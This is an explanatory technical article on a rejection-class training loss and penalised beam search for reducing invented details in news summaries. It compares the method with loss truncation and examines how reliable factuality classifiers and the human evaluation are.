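# "Learning with Rejection": Jackie Chi Kit Cheung and colleagues' method for reducing hallucination in text summaries

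## Why do summarisation models invent details, and can training loss show where they learned to?

Learning with rejection trains a summarisation model, a program that writes short versions of documents, to invent fewer details. Meng Cao, Yue Dong, Jingyi He and Jackie Chi Kit Cheung proposed it in *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization*, published in December 2022 in the proceedings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing. The method adds a rejection class to the model's outputs, which the model can choose during training instead of learning a detail that the source document does not support. When the model later writes summaries, the probability it gives to that class is used to penalise doubtful candidates. Cheung, the last author, works on the evaluation of language systems at McGill University. He supervised the doctorate of Cao, the first author, there and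 at Mila, the Quebec AI institute.

The method is meant for abstractive summaries, which restate a document in new words instead of copying whole sentences from it, as extractive summaries do. A model that rephrases can also add content the source does not support, which is called a hallucination. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent information in the document, from extrinsic ones, which add information the document does not contain. Given an article that names Sadiq Khan as a likely rival in the race for mayor of London, one model tested in the paper called Khan a former mayor, an intrinsic hallucination. Another gave the candidate Zac Goldsmith the first name Nigel, an extrinsic one.

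A hallucination can still be true. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) give the example of a BBC article on asylum seekers that refers only to "Mr Juncker", which a model summarised using "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The added title and first name are factual hallucinations because they are correct but don't appear in the article. The team labelled 2,838 named entities (people, places, dates, numbers) in 800 summaries by one model and found 441 factual hallucinations and 421 non-factual ones, so an added name or number was about as likely to be right as wrong. Maynez and colleagues, who used older models and judged each summary as a whole, had found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong.

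### How noisy references teach invention

A summarisation model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It trains on pairs of a document and a reference summary, the human-written summary that it should learn to reproduce. At each position in the reference the model has the document and the reference tokens so far, and it spreads probability over its whole vocabulary for the next token. The loss at that position is

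loss = −log p(reference token | document, earlier reference tokens)

The loss is about 0.1 for a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 for one to which it gave 0.01. Standard (maximum-likelihood) training adjusts the model to lower this loss on every reference token alike.

The training loss also covers tokens the model has no way of knowing. If a reference summary mentions a sum of money that the document does not, the model cannot work out the right figure, but it can still lower its loss by learning that some figure belongs at that point and spreading probability over figures of the usual size. It learns the habit of writing a figure, and keeps that habit when a new document contains no figure.

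Cao and colleagues illustrate this with a BBC article about a planned cancer research centre in Manchester. The reference summary says that the plans have received a £12.8m funding boost from the government, but the article mentions funding without giving a sum. After standard training, BART, a widely used language model of the time, produced six candidate summaries. All six say that the University of Manchester "has been awarded" money to help fund the centre, and they differ only in the amount: £3.5m, £1.3m, £1.2m, £1.5m, £5m and £4.5m. BART had not trained on this reference, because the article came from the test set, but it had learned from others like it. Picking the best of the six doesn't help either. A sum has to follow "has been awarded", and that phrase was so probable that the search had already dropped the candidates without it.

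The article comes from XSum, a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary. That summary is the article's own introductory sentence, which the makers of the dataset separated from the rest. Journalists tend to put a full name, a place or a figure in the introduction and not repeat it, so the remaining text doesn't support those details. A noisy reference is one that contains such unsupported details. When Maynez and colleagues had three annotators check 500 XSum references, 76.9% contained at least one word that all three marked as unsupported. In *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021) put the figure for the training data at around 70%, citing that study among others.

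The unsupported details in the references are presumably true, since the journalist knew the story. The model learns to add such details but lacks the journalist's knowledge, so mostly accurate training data can produce false summaries. Noise in the data explains only some of the errors, though. Maynez and colleagues found intrinsic hallucinations, which garble what the article says, in only 7.4% of the references they checked, against 17% to 20% of the summaries by the four models they tested. These errors look more like a weakness of the models than something they learned from the data.

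Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, attribute the damage from bad references to the logarithm in the loss. As the probability of a reference token approaches zero, its loss approaches infinity, so the model can't ignore even a few bad references. They illustrate this by fitting a single bell curve to numbers that form a large valid cluster around zero and a smaller invalid one well to the right. The curve that minimises log loss spreads across both clusters and peaks at about 3, a value that hardly occurs in the data. Their example from real text is a headline saying that Microsoft made an upgrade available on "Thursday", over an article that doesn't mention the day. A model that gives "Thursday" a high probability here will also invent dates elsewhere.

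### Loss truncation

Learning with rejection and an older technique, loss truncation, both assume that unsupported details are hard to predict and should therefore have high loss. Loss truncation ignores the training examples or tokens with the highest loss. Every training run computes the loss anyway, so nobody has to label references by hand or build a second model to check them.

Kang and Hashimoto truncate whole examples. They first train on everything in the standard way, because losses early in training are a poor guide to which examples are bad, and because the model can still learn to write fluent sentences from a noisy reference. They then keep a running record of the losses on the last 10,000 examples and estimate the threshold that a chosen fraction *c* of them exceed. From then on, they set the loss of any example above the threshold to zero, so it no longer changes the model.

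They also give a mathematical argument. What one would like to minimise is the total variation distance between the model's output and human text, which measures how well the best possible judge could tell the two apart. It never exceeds 1, so a few bad references cannot dominate it, but it is hard to optimise directly. Kang and Hashimoto prove that

(distance)² ≤ ½ KL(truncated data ‖ model) + 2*c* + *c*²

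where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the log loss minus a term that does not depend on the model. Take a model that fits 90% of the data perfectly and gives the other 10% zero probability. The true distance is 0.1. The usual bound, without truncation, is infinite, while the bound with *c* = 0.1 comes to about 0.46. This is a good reason to drop something. It is not a reason to think that the high-loss examples are the noisy ones, because the inequality holds whichever tenth of the data one removes. Choosing by loss is a heuristic, and it needs evidence of its own.

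Goyal and colleagues excluded individual high-loss tokens from training instead of whole examples. They reasoned that an XSum reference has perhaps three or four unsupported words out of twenty, and averaging the loss over the sentence makes them hard to detect. They trained BART normally for 5,000 steps, then ignored the half of the tokens with the highest loss for another 5,000. This lowered the rate of factual errors on XSum, while excluding whole high-loss summaries did no better than standard training.

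In one of their examples, the reference says that the Bristol flanker Jack Lam has signed a two-year contract with the Championship club until 2018, but the article never gives Lam's first name, position or league, or the year. Truncation removed "Jack", "Championship", "until" and "2018". It also removed "flank" but kept the second half of the word, "er", which is easy to predict after "flank". Truncation can miss the later tokens of an invented phrase in this way, because only the first has to be hard to predict.

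Cao and colleagues also object to truncation because dropping many examples wastes data and pushes the model towards copying from the source, while dropping single tokens teaches it nothing about what to write at that point. A rejection class is supposed to fill that gap.

### Does high loss mark the noise?

Kang and Hashimoto checked the premise on Gigaword, a dataset of news articles and their headlines. They read 300 headlines and judged that 35% required facts absent from the article. The average loss was 34.3 for those headlines and 20.5 for the rest, and more than 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40 needed new facts. Some of the difference could come from length, since a headline's loss adds up over its tokens and an extra fact takes extra words. In their main experiment, they set *c* to 0.6, which removed 60% of the examples. If 35% is about right for the whole dataset, at least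 a quarter of all examples were supported headlines that were removed.

Goyal and colleagues followed individual tokens through training. In a reference summary about a bomb hoax at a party office in Belfast, the model gave the supported word "package" a high probability early on and learned the unsupported word "Party" only later. They report that the model's confidence was lower for unsupported tokens than for supported ones throughout training, but the only evidence they print is this example. The rate of factual errors in the model's own XSum summaries rose gradually during training, as expected if it learns invented material last.

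*MANTRA* (2025), a study of models that describe computer code in words, provides newer support. When 5% of the training examples were noisy, those examples had an average loss of 5.36 in the first epoch (one pass through the training data), compared with 4.86 for the clean ones. However, the researchers had added the noise deliberately, and I would not expect a journalist's plausible extra detail to stand out as much.

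The strongest evidence against the premise comes from Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*. They fine-tuned BART on five datasets and compared the losses of noisy and clean references, counting a reference as noisy if it contained a name, date or number that did not appear in the source. After one epoch, the noisy references had a higher average loss in all five datasets, but the differences were only 0.006 to 0.214, and the two distributions overlapped so heavily that no threshold could separate them.

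Before fine-tuning, these whole-reference losses averaged as high as 19.2, which is odd because guessing at random from BART's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would give a loss of only 10.8. The averages may include something besides ordinary words, perhaps the padding that fills short texts up to a fixed length, which would obscure any real difference. The losses on named entities alone look normal and are more informative. The table shows them with the hallucination rate (the share of generated texts with at least one entity not found in the source) for each kind of training that Flores and Cohan tried.

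| Dataset | Loss on unsupported entities | Loss on supported entities | Hallucination rate, standard training | Truncation by whole-example loss | Truncation by entity loss | Cleaning: drop the sentence | Cleaning: drop the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane (medical abstracts) | 1.592 | 0.331 | 69.3% | 42.7% | 20.6% | 42.1% | 37.1% |
| MedEasi (medical sentences) | 2.070 | 0.443 | 35.7% | 4.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
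| ASSET (simplified sentences) | 3.392 | 0.300 | 17.0% | 14.2% | 6.9% | 12.8% | 22.3% |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 1.842 | 1.447 | 68.1% | 58.8% | 61.3% | 32.0% | 66.7% |
| XSum (news) | 0.946 | 1.354 | 76.9% | 72.6% | 75.5% | 70.0% | 69.3% |

On four of the datasets, unsupported entities had higher loss than supported ones, as the premise suggests. The reverse was true on XSum, the dataset that Cao and colleagues used, where unsupported entities had a loss of 0.946 and supported ones 1.354. Truncation by entity loss worked well on the three datasets with a wide gap but brought almost no improvement on XSum. On Cochrane, where it worked, it also reduced the overlap in wording with the reference summaries by about half.

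The choice of starting model may explain part of the XSum result. Flores and Cohan began with a version of BART already tuned on XSum, so it had been trained on these references, including their unsupported details, before anyone measured the loss. Even before further training, its losses on the two kinds of entity were nearly equal (1.865 and 1.934), while the other four datasets already showed a gap. Cao and colleagues started from plain BART, as did Goyal and colleagues, so invented details may well have produced the high loss that the premise requires when their models were first trained on them. The other possibility is that many of XSum's unsupported details are easy to guess. Repeating the measurement from plain BART would help distinguish between these explanations.

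The methods in the cleaning columns don't use training loss to find unsupported details. Flores and Cohan looked for entities missing from the source and deleted either the sentence containing them or the whole example. On XSum this removed almost half of the training set and still left a hallucination rate of about 70%, perhaps because the model had already learned to hallucinate in the earlier tuning. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, had more success with a classifier trained on human annotations, which identified unsupported words so that training could skip them. Measured by the same classifier, the share of XSum summaries with an error fell from 74.0% to 61.4%, compared with 70.9% for loss truncation. Human raters' preferences followed the same order. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) uses a similar method with newer models, excluding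 passages identified as hallucinated from the loss but keeping them as context.

High loss can also come from a reference that is correct but difficult, as Cao and colleagues point out. For example, an article might list several figures while the reference gives their total. The article fully supports the total, but a model that cannot add will have as high a loss on it as on an invented figure. Their method might then reject the token instead of learning it, and they left open how often that happens.

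## How does a model learn to reject a token?

Cao and colleagues took the rejection class from image classification, where wrong labels cause a problem similar to that of unsupported details in reference summaries. In *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) trained a network to classify photographs by the object they show. It had one output for each kind of object and an extra one for what they call abstention. The network could put probability on this extra class instead of on a label it could not predict. Abstaining lowered the ordinary loss on a photograph but added a penalty, scaled by a weight called α (alpha).

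### Abstaining on smudged photographs

In their simplest experiment, Thulasidasan and colleagues put random labels on 10% of 5,000 training photographs and added a smudge to exactly those photographs. An ordinary network trained on this set labeled under 75% of the test photographs correctly, compared with over 82% for one trained on uncorrupted data. The abstaining network could not abstain for its first 20 epochs, which let it learn the easy patterns quickly. Once it could abstain, it did so on all but the easiest photographs, and then on fewer and fewer. Between epochs 120 and 150 it abstained on about 10% of the training set, which were the smudged photographs. In the test set, it also abstained on most of the smudged photographs and very few others. When the researchers removed the smudge from one of these photographs, the network labeled it correctly.

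The network had learned on its own that labels on smudged photographs were unpredictable, and it could apply this to photographs it had never seen. Loss truncation can't do that, because it only discards training data.

A smudge is an unusually clear mark, though. In a harder version, the team put random labels on every picture of a monkey, and the network abstained on about 80% of the monkeys in the test set. When the random labels fell on photographs with nothing in common, the network had no feature to learn. In that case, the team used abstention only to find and remove bad training examples, then trained an ordinary network on the rest. News summaries probably fall between the smudged photographs and the ones with nothing in common. An article that discusses funding without giving a sum differs from one that gives it, but a missing figure is a subtler cue than a smudge.

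If the penalty weight α is very small, the network can abstain on every example with almost no penalty, and if it is very large, the network never abstains. Thulasidasan and colleagues started α low when abstention began and raised it after every epoch. They prove that with a fixed α and unlimited training, the network ends up abstaining on either all examples or none. Raising α prevented total abstention but not the opposite outcome. After epoch 160, when they lowered the learning rate, the network began to memorise the random labels. They therefore used a separate validation set to decide which epoch's network to use. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) uses the same loss and adjusts α during training to keep accuracy within a target range while abstaining as little as possible.

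Cao and colleagues instead fixed α at 1.0. The proof about unlimited training may matter little here, because the training command they released with their code runs for at most three epochs, while the smudge experiment ran for 200.

### The rejection loss

In the summarisation model, the rejection class is one extra entry in the vocabulary. At each position, the model spreads its probability over the ordinary tokens and this class. The loss is

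loss = (1 − *r*)*H* + α log(1/(1 − *r*)), where *H* = −log(*p*/(1 − *r*))

Here *r* is the rejection probability, *p* is the probability of the reference token, and α is the penalty weight. Dividing *p* by 1 − *r* gives the probability the reference token would have if the rejection class did not exist, so *H* is the ordinary loss computed without that class. The first term shrinks as *r* rises, while the second grows from zero at *r* = 0 without limit as *r* approaches one.

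With *r* at zero, the formula reduces to standard training. Cao and colleagues hold it there for an initial number of steps, so that the model can absorb easy patterns first, but they don't give the number. (The 500 warm-up steps in their settings belong to the learning-rate schedule.)

To see when the model rejects, consider a small increase in *r* alone. The ordinary tokens all lose probability in the same proportion, so *H* stays the same. The first term falls at the rate *H*, while the penalty rises at the rate α/(1 − *r*). The increase therefore pays as long as *H* is greater than α/(1 − *r*), or equivalently

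(1 − *r*)*H* > α

When *H* is above α, *r* settles where the two sides are equal, at

*r* = 1 − α/*H*

When *H* is below α, any rejection increases the loss, so *r* falls towards zero. For α = 1, the threshold is a token probability of about 0.37, whose negative natural logarithm is 1. For α = 2, it is about 0.14, so with a larger α the model rejects only more surprising tokens.

If the model gives a reference token a probability of 0.02, excluding the rejection class, the token's *H* is 3.91. With α = 1, *r* settles at 1 − 1/3.91, or about 0.74. The table gives the results for this token and three others. "Pull" is how strongly a training step raises the reference token's score, relative to standard training.

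| Probability of reference token | *H* | *r* when α = 1 | Pull when α = 1 | *r* when α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.38 | 62% | 0 |
| 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.74 | 26% | 0.49 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 0.89 | 11% | 0.78 |

Thulasidasan and colleagues derive the gradient that determines this pull. Once *r* has settled, two terms in the gradient cancel, leaving the standard pull multiplied by 1 − *r*. For the token with probability 0.02, the model still learns about a quarter as fast as it would in standard training, whereas truncation would reduce the pull to zero.

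The loss itself also grows much more slowly. With α = 1 and *r* at its best value, it equals 1 + log *H*. A token with a probability of one in a million has a loss of 3.6 instead of 13.8. This eases the problem Kang and Hashimoto described, where a few impossible tokens dominate training.

The remaining pull lets the model still learn a correct but difficult token, such as a total it has to add up, though more slowly. But the model also keeps learning the invented figures. Each repetition lowers *H* a little, which lowers *r* and strengthens the pull again. An abstaining network with a fixed α can end up memorising its bad labels in this way.

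When a label is correct, the weaker pull towards it is only a disadvantage. *Controlled abstention neural networks for identifying skillful predictions for classification problems* (2021) compares this loss with a variant that counts an abstention as "not wrong". The variant did better on the problems tested, and the paper suggests this is because it pulls harder towards the correct class.

All these numbers come from an idealised calculation. The released training command also uses label smoothing, a common technique that keeps a model's predictions from becoming overconfident. The standard version in fairseq, the software library the code builds on, trains the model to give the reference token 90% of the probability and spread the other 10% evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. If this smoothed loss replaces *H*, even a perfectly predictable token has a loss of about 1.4, which is above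 the threshold for α = 1, so *r* would never settle below about 0.29.

### What the rejection probability measures

The model has to produce *r* from the document and the preceding words, before it knows the reference token, so it can't set *r* separately for each token as the calculation has so far assumed. It can only learn which kinds of context tend to have a high loss. Since the formula is linear in *H*, the best *r* for such a context is 1 − α/*H̄*, where *H̄* is the average *H* there. After "has been awarded £", when the article gives no sum, the average is high because so many figures could follow.

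This brings *r* close to ordinary uncertainty. If the model's probabilities are accurate, its average loss in a context equals the entropy of its distribution over the next token. Entropy is a standard measure of uncertainty that is zero when one token is certain and large when many are plausible. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a reason to expect such accuracy from standard training, because if scaling a model's higher probabilities up or down would lower the loss, training has not yet reached a minimum. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Steven Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared entropy with loss in models of up to about 70 billion parameters. They describe the two as close at first, with a gap that grows as a model writes more. An XSum summary has only about twenty words, so the gap should be small. These are averages over many texts, however, and a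 model can be right on average and still misjudge a particular context.

If six figures are equally likely after a pound sign, the entropy is 1.79 and, with α = 1, *r* settles at 0.44. If two names are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69 and *r* is zero, although the model would pick the wrong name half the time. A detail that is missing from the article but easy to guess, such as "Jean-Claude" before "Juncker", would also have a low loss and so would not be rejected. The formula separates details the model can predict from details it can't, regardless of whether they are true or supported by the article. This helps with factuality only to the extent that the details the model can't predict are also the false or unsupported ones.

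For any value of *r* below one, the ordinary tokens' part of the loss is lowest when their probabilities match how often each one comes next in the references, just as in standard training. A model with unlimited data and capacity would therefore be as likely to write an invented figure after training with rejection as after standard training, though *r* could serve as a warning. Any improvement from the training alone must come from a limited model using less of its capacity on unpredictable details.

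The rejection loss applies only to named entities, and all other tokens get standard training. The notes to the released code explain that this is because a model can be unsure of the wording without being unsure of any fact. For example, it might be unsure whether to write that a university "has been awarded", "has received" or "is to get" some money. According to Cao and colleagues, uncertainty over an entity is mainly about whether the information is correct, while elsewhere it also reflects the many ways to phrase a sentence.

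A script marks the positions of the entities in each reference beforehand. This preprocessing is automatic and the method requires no labelling, but the paper is inaccurate in saying that it requires no preprocessing either.

### Regularised decoding

A trained model usually writes a summary by beam search. It keeps several unfinished candidates, extends each by one token, retains those with the best scores and repeats this until the candidates are complete. The score is normally the log-probability of the text. Regularised decoding subtracts a penalty:

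score = log *p*(summary | document) − λ × penalty

The weight λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ordinary decoding. As in the training loss, log(1/(1 − *r*)) measures doubt at each position. One version of the penalty takes the mean of this quantity over all positions in the summary. Another takes the maximum, so the penalty depends only on the most doubtful token.

The model never outputs the rejection class. A summary with a gap would be of little use, and the model has never had to continue from one because the reference summaries contain none. At each step, Cao and colleagues limit the choice to ordinary tokens and divide their probabilities by 1 − *r*, where *r* is the probability of the rejection class, so that they add up to one.

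Because *r* depends on the preceding words, it is the same for every possible next token, and the penalty lowers all their scores by the same amount. The penalty therefore can't favour £1.2m over £3.5m. It can only lower the score of the opening "has been awarded £" relative to one that doesn't lead to an unknown figure. With a beam of one (greedy decoding), the penalty doesn't affect which token is chosen. With a wider beam it can help, but only if another opening is still among the candidates when the model reaches the doubtful position.

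The paper's text describes the main penalty as a sum, but its formula uses a mean. Suppose one token in a 20-token summary has *r* = 0.74 and the others have *r* = 0. With λ = 2, a summed penalty is equivalent to dividing the summary's probability by about 15. A mean penalty is equivalent to lowering it by about 13%, which would rarely change which candidate is chosen.

The released command for writing summaries sets λ to 2 and switches on an option that, according to fairseq's *Command-line Tools*, compares "unnormalized hypothesis scores", which are scores not divided by length. This fits a sum, since beam search adds up scores token by token, but doesn't prove it. The paper's results also suggest a sum. With λ = 5, the main penalty lowered ROUGE-1, a score for word overlap with the reference summary, from 45.1 to 41.4, while the maximum version lowered it only to 43.9. A mean should have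 had the weaker effect because it can't be larger than the maximum, whereas a sum is at least as large. The formula therefore most likely includes a division by length that the experiments did not use.

The rejection loss applies only to named entities, so it does not directly target errors in other words. In one of the paper's examples, the source article reports that a Belfast court granted bail to a woman accused of killing a child, on condition that she stay in hospital. BART with standard training wrote that she was charged with murdering her "two-year-old daughter" and was in custody at the Royal Victoria Hospital. The article doesn't give the child's age or sex or name the hospital, and the summary from the new method omits these details. However, that summary says the woman "has been remanded in custody after a judge granted her bail", which contradicts itself. The rejection loss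 did not apply to "custody" because it is not a named entity.

For the article on the Manchester research centre, the model trained with rejection still begins with "The University of Manchester has been awarded £" when it decodes greedily. If it is allowed to output the rejection class, it does so in place of the figure and then continues with "m to help fund its new cancer research centre". With regularised decoding, Cao and colleagues got a different sentence, that details of the university's new centre "have been revealed". This avoids the invented sum but also leaves out the funding, which the article mentions and which was the news in the reference summary. A sentence that reported the funding without an amount would have been better, but the penalty only affects the ranking of candidates that the beam search has kept.

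## Did the method make summaries more factual?

To test the method, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned BART-large on XSum for 20,000 steps with α = 1 and had it summarise 3,000 articles from the test set. They compared it with five baselines: BART with standard training, truncation of whole examples, truncation of single tokens, and two versions of reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards. The second version penalises entities that a classifier labels non-factual.

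Three automatic classifiers scored the summaries. FactCC and DAE each label a summary as supported by the article or not. EntFA labels each named entity, and its score is the share labeled as non-factual hallucinations, so lower is better. EntFA does not penalize true details that are missing from the article. The table gives the main results, using the setting for each kind of truncation that scored most factual on FactCC and DAE. "New words" is the share of a summary's words that are not in the article.

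| Method | FactCC | DAE | EntFA | New words | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 22.8% | 34.6% | 17.2% | 27.9% | 45.1 |
| Whole-example truncation (*c* = 0.7) | 25.5% | 38.8% | 15.9% | 26.6% | 42.7 |
| Token truncation (*c* = 0.7) | 27.2% | 41.7% | 19.9% | 24.0% | 35.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with factuality rewards | 24.0% | 40.8% | 7.5% | 26.9% | 43.0 |
| Rejection, λ = 0 | 26.1% | 39.1% | 13.5% | 28.1% | 45.1 |
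| Rejection, λ = 2 | 29.3% | 42.6% | 11.5% | 28.1% | 43.4 |
| Rejection, λ = 5 | 32.3% | 43.4% | 10.8% | 29.0% | 41.4 |

Cao and colleagues report improvements of 41.7% on FactCC and 25.4% on DAE for λ = 5, relative to the low scores from standard training. The absolute gains are 9.5 and 8.8 percentage points, and both classifiers still label most of the summaries as not factual (68% for FactCC and 57% for DAE).

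Reinforcement learning did better than rejection on EntFA, with 7.5% against 10.8%. Cao and colleagues suggest this is because EntFA also supplied the rewards for the reinforcement learning baseline. On the other two classifiers, rejection with λ = 2 scored higher than reinforcement learning, at a similar ROUGE-1.

The paper gives two EntFA figures for standard training, 17.2% in the table and 15.5% in the text. The percentage changes in the table are consistent only with 17.2%, so 15.5% is probably a mistake. If 15.5% were correct, training with rejection on its own would have lowered the rate by 2.0 points instead of 3.7.

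### Training and search

With λ = 0, the search doesn't use the rejection probability, so any gain should come from the training. This setting produced about half of the total gain on DAE and a third of the gain on FactCC, and ROUGE-1 stayed at 45.1. Increasing λ to 2 raised DAE by another 3.5 points and lowered ROUGE-1 by 1.7. Increasing it from 2 to 5 raised DAE by only 0.8 and lowered ROUGE-1 by a further 2.0.

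The 4.5-point DAE gain at λ = 0 is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of articles, which would rarely produce a difference of more than about 2.4 points with 3,000 articles. A more serious concern is that Cao and colleagues trained the rejection model themselves but used a ready-made checkpoint for standard BART. Goyal and colleagues had found that factual errors on XSum increase during training, so a difference in the amount of training could also affect the scores. Training a standard model with the same settings would have isolated the effect of the rejection loss.

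Cao and colleagues also tested beam sizes from 1 to 32, where the beam size is the number of unfinished candidates that the search keeps. Standard BART became slightly more factual with a wider beam. The new method's error rate was almost the same as BART's at a beam size of 1 but fell rapidly as the beam widened.

The penalty can't change which token greedy decoding chooses, so this result is expected for the penalty. But greedy decoding also tests the training alone, and it shows almost no gain, although the model with λ = 0 clearly beat standard BART at a beam size of 6. This may be because training with rejection spreads probability more thinly over figures the model can't know. Greedy decoding still picks the most likely figure, while a wider search can find a sentence without a figure that has a higher overall probability. If so, the training and the penalty both depend on the search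 having an alternative sentence to choose.

### Copying, vagueness and ROUGE

A summariser can easily avoid inventing things by copying more from the article. In *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021), Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues sorted the Gigaword training headlines into four groups by the share of words that came from the article, and fine-tuned a BART model on each group. Annotators then checked each model's headlines for 200 articles. The model trained on the group with the least copying took 50% of its words from the article and scored 72% for faithfulness, compared with 87% and 89% for the model trained on the group with the most copying. FactCC and DAE scores also rose with the amount of copying.

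Ladhak and colleagues therefore argue that a method should have to beat a model that copies equally often. Loss truncation scored 87.2%, against 83.3% for standard training, but it also copied more. A model that copied equally often would have scored about 87.8%, estimated by drawing a line between the two nearest comparison models. Loss truncation fell slightly short of that, so training on headlines with more copying would have worked at least as well.

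They left out XSum because so many of its references contain hallucinations. Cao and colleagues ran a simpler version of the test on XSum, plotting DAE scores against copying for their method and for whole-example truncation, without training comparison models. Summaries from truncation became more factual as they copied more, while those from the new method became more factual as they copied less. Less copying usually makes summaries less faithful, so copying can't explain the new method's gain. I think this is one of the paper's better results.

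But a summary can also easily avoid errors by being vague. The new summary of the Manchester article, that details of a research centre "have been revealed", contains little that could be wrong. Neither the three classifiers nor the count of new words would detect the missing information, but ROUGE-1 might, and ROUGE-1 scores fell as λ rose.

Cao and colleagues attribute this fall to more abstract wording. They rule out length, because the summaries averaged about eighteen words at every λ. They also suggest that standard training encourages hallucination because hallucination raises ROUGE. For example, a sentence with an invented sum shares more words with the reference than one that mentions no sum.

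The second point is plausible, but abstract wording explains little of the drop. ROUGE-1 fell by 1.7 points between λ = 0 and λ = 2, while the share of new words stayed at 28.1% and the share of new word pairs rose by only 0.6 points. Some of the lost overlap must come from omitting unsupported details that appear in the references, which is harmless, but some could come from omitting facts that the article supports. Telling these apart would require checking how much of each article's main content the summaries keep.

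### How far can the classifiers be trusted?

FactCC's makers trained it on artificial errors, which they created by altering correct sentences according to rules. XSum models make different mistakes. Goyal and Durrett trained classifiers on similar artificial errors and tested them on XSum summaries that people had labelled. The sentence-level classifier had a balanced accuracy of 50.9%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of factual summaries a classifier accepts and the share of faulty ones it catches, so guessing gives 50%. In *SummaC* (2021), a comparison of such classifiers, one trained on FactCC's artificial data scored 57.6% on XSum.

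DAE checks each grammatical link between two words in the summary, such as the link between a verb and its subject, and fails the whole summary if the article doesn't support any one of these links. Its first version also learned from artificial errors and scored 50.8% in the same comparison. Cao and colleagues used the later version, which Goyal and Durrett trained on 2,000 human-labelled XSum examples and which scored 78.7% in Goyal and Durrett's own test.

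*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) compared scores from FactCC and the first version of DAE with human judgements of 1,000 XSum summaries written by older models. After allowing for differences between the models, the correlation was 0.07 for FactCC and 0.04 for DAE, below the 0.15 for ROUGE-1. Rank correlations were higher, at 0.25 for FactCC and 0.28 for DAE, but still weak.

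The later DAE did better when tested. In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) combined nine sets of human labels and separated the summaries by the age of the model that wrote them. On XSum summaries by BART and similar models, DAE was the best of the nine classifiers they tested. Its balanced accuracy was 73.1%, or 70.2% with a single threshold for all the data. *FIZZ* (2024) introduced a newer classifier that scored 69.3% on the same summaries, within the margin of error of DAE's 70.2%. Four methods that prompt ChatGPT scored between 55% and 63%.

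An inaccurate classifier doesn't necessarily exaggerate a gain. If it makes mistakes equally often on both methods' summaries, the mistakes dilute the difference. At a balanced accuracy of *B*,

measured gain = true gain × (2*B* − 1)

With *B* = 0.731, DAE's score would rise by a little under half of any real improvement, so its 8.8-point gain would correspond to a true gain of about 19 points. For FactCC, with *B* = 0.576, the same calculation converts a 9.5-point gain into a true gain of more than 60, which is not credible. Either FactCC is much more accurate on BART's summaries than on the older ones in *SummaC*, or some of its gain reflects something other than factuality. For instance, FactCC may flag fewer errors in summaries that contain fewer names and figures.

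Newer classifiers have a weakness of this kind. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) added phrases with no factual content, such as "the document discusses", to summaries. The scores of several classifiers rose by 0.1 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as when people corrected errors. In one example, adding a sentence that said the summary agreed with the document raised a score from 0.33 to 0.76. Ramprasad and Wallace did not test FactCC or DAE, but their result is a reason to treat factuality scores with caution when a method makes summaries vaguer.

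This padding had little effect on a GPT-4o-mini prompt, but the model sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. When the source contradicted well-known facts, it ranked a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate.

Two studies from 2025 found similar problems outside short news summaries. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, rewording a summary without changing its meaning changed the scores of all six classifiers tested to some degree. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* found that different hallucination scores correlated weakly or not at all with one another on a question-answering dataset and a dialogue dataset.

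### What human readers preferred

In the abstract of their 2022 paper, Cao and colleagues claim better factuality than five baselines "in automatic and human evaluations", but the human evaluation covered only two of those baselines. They drew 150 articles from the test set and showed annotators two summaries of each in random order, one from the new method with λ = 2. The annotators chose the summary that was more faithful to the article, or marked the two as equally factual or equally non-factual. They were told not to use outside knowledge beyond common sense, so a true detail that wasn't in the article counted as an error.

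| New method compared with | Better | Worse | Equally factual | Equally non-factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 39.3% | 23.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Token truncation (*c* = 0.5) | 32.0% | 26.0% | 22.7% | 19.3% |

Cao and colleagues don't report a significance test, but their percentages are enough to calculate one. A sign test ignores ties and gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a result at least as lopsided. Against standard training, the new method won 59 of the 94 pairs that weren't ties, for a *p*-value of about 0.02. Against token truncation it won 48 of 87, for a *p*-value of about 0.4, which is compatible with no difference. At the same rate of wins, it would take about 360 untied pairs to bring *p* down to 0.05.

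The truncation baseline was also not the strongest available. Token truncation scored 36.6% on DAE with *c* = 0.5 and 41.7% with *c* = 0.7. The stronger setting had a much lower ROUGE-1, which may be why Cheung and colleagues didn't choose it.

Before the evaluation, Cao and colleagues removed pairs of summaries that shared more than 70% of their words. This saves the annotators time but also removes many articles on which the method makes little difference. The method's 16-point lead over standard training therefore applies to articles where the summaries clearly differ, and would probably be smaller over the whole test set.

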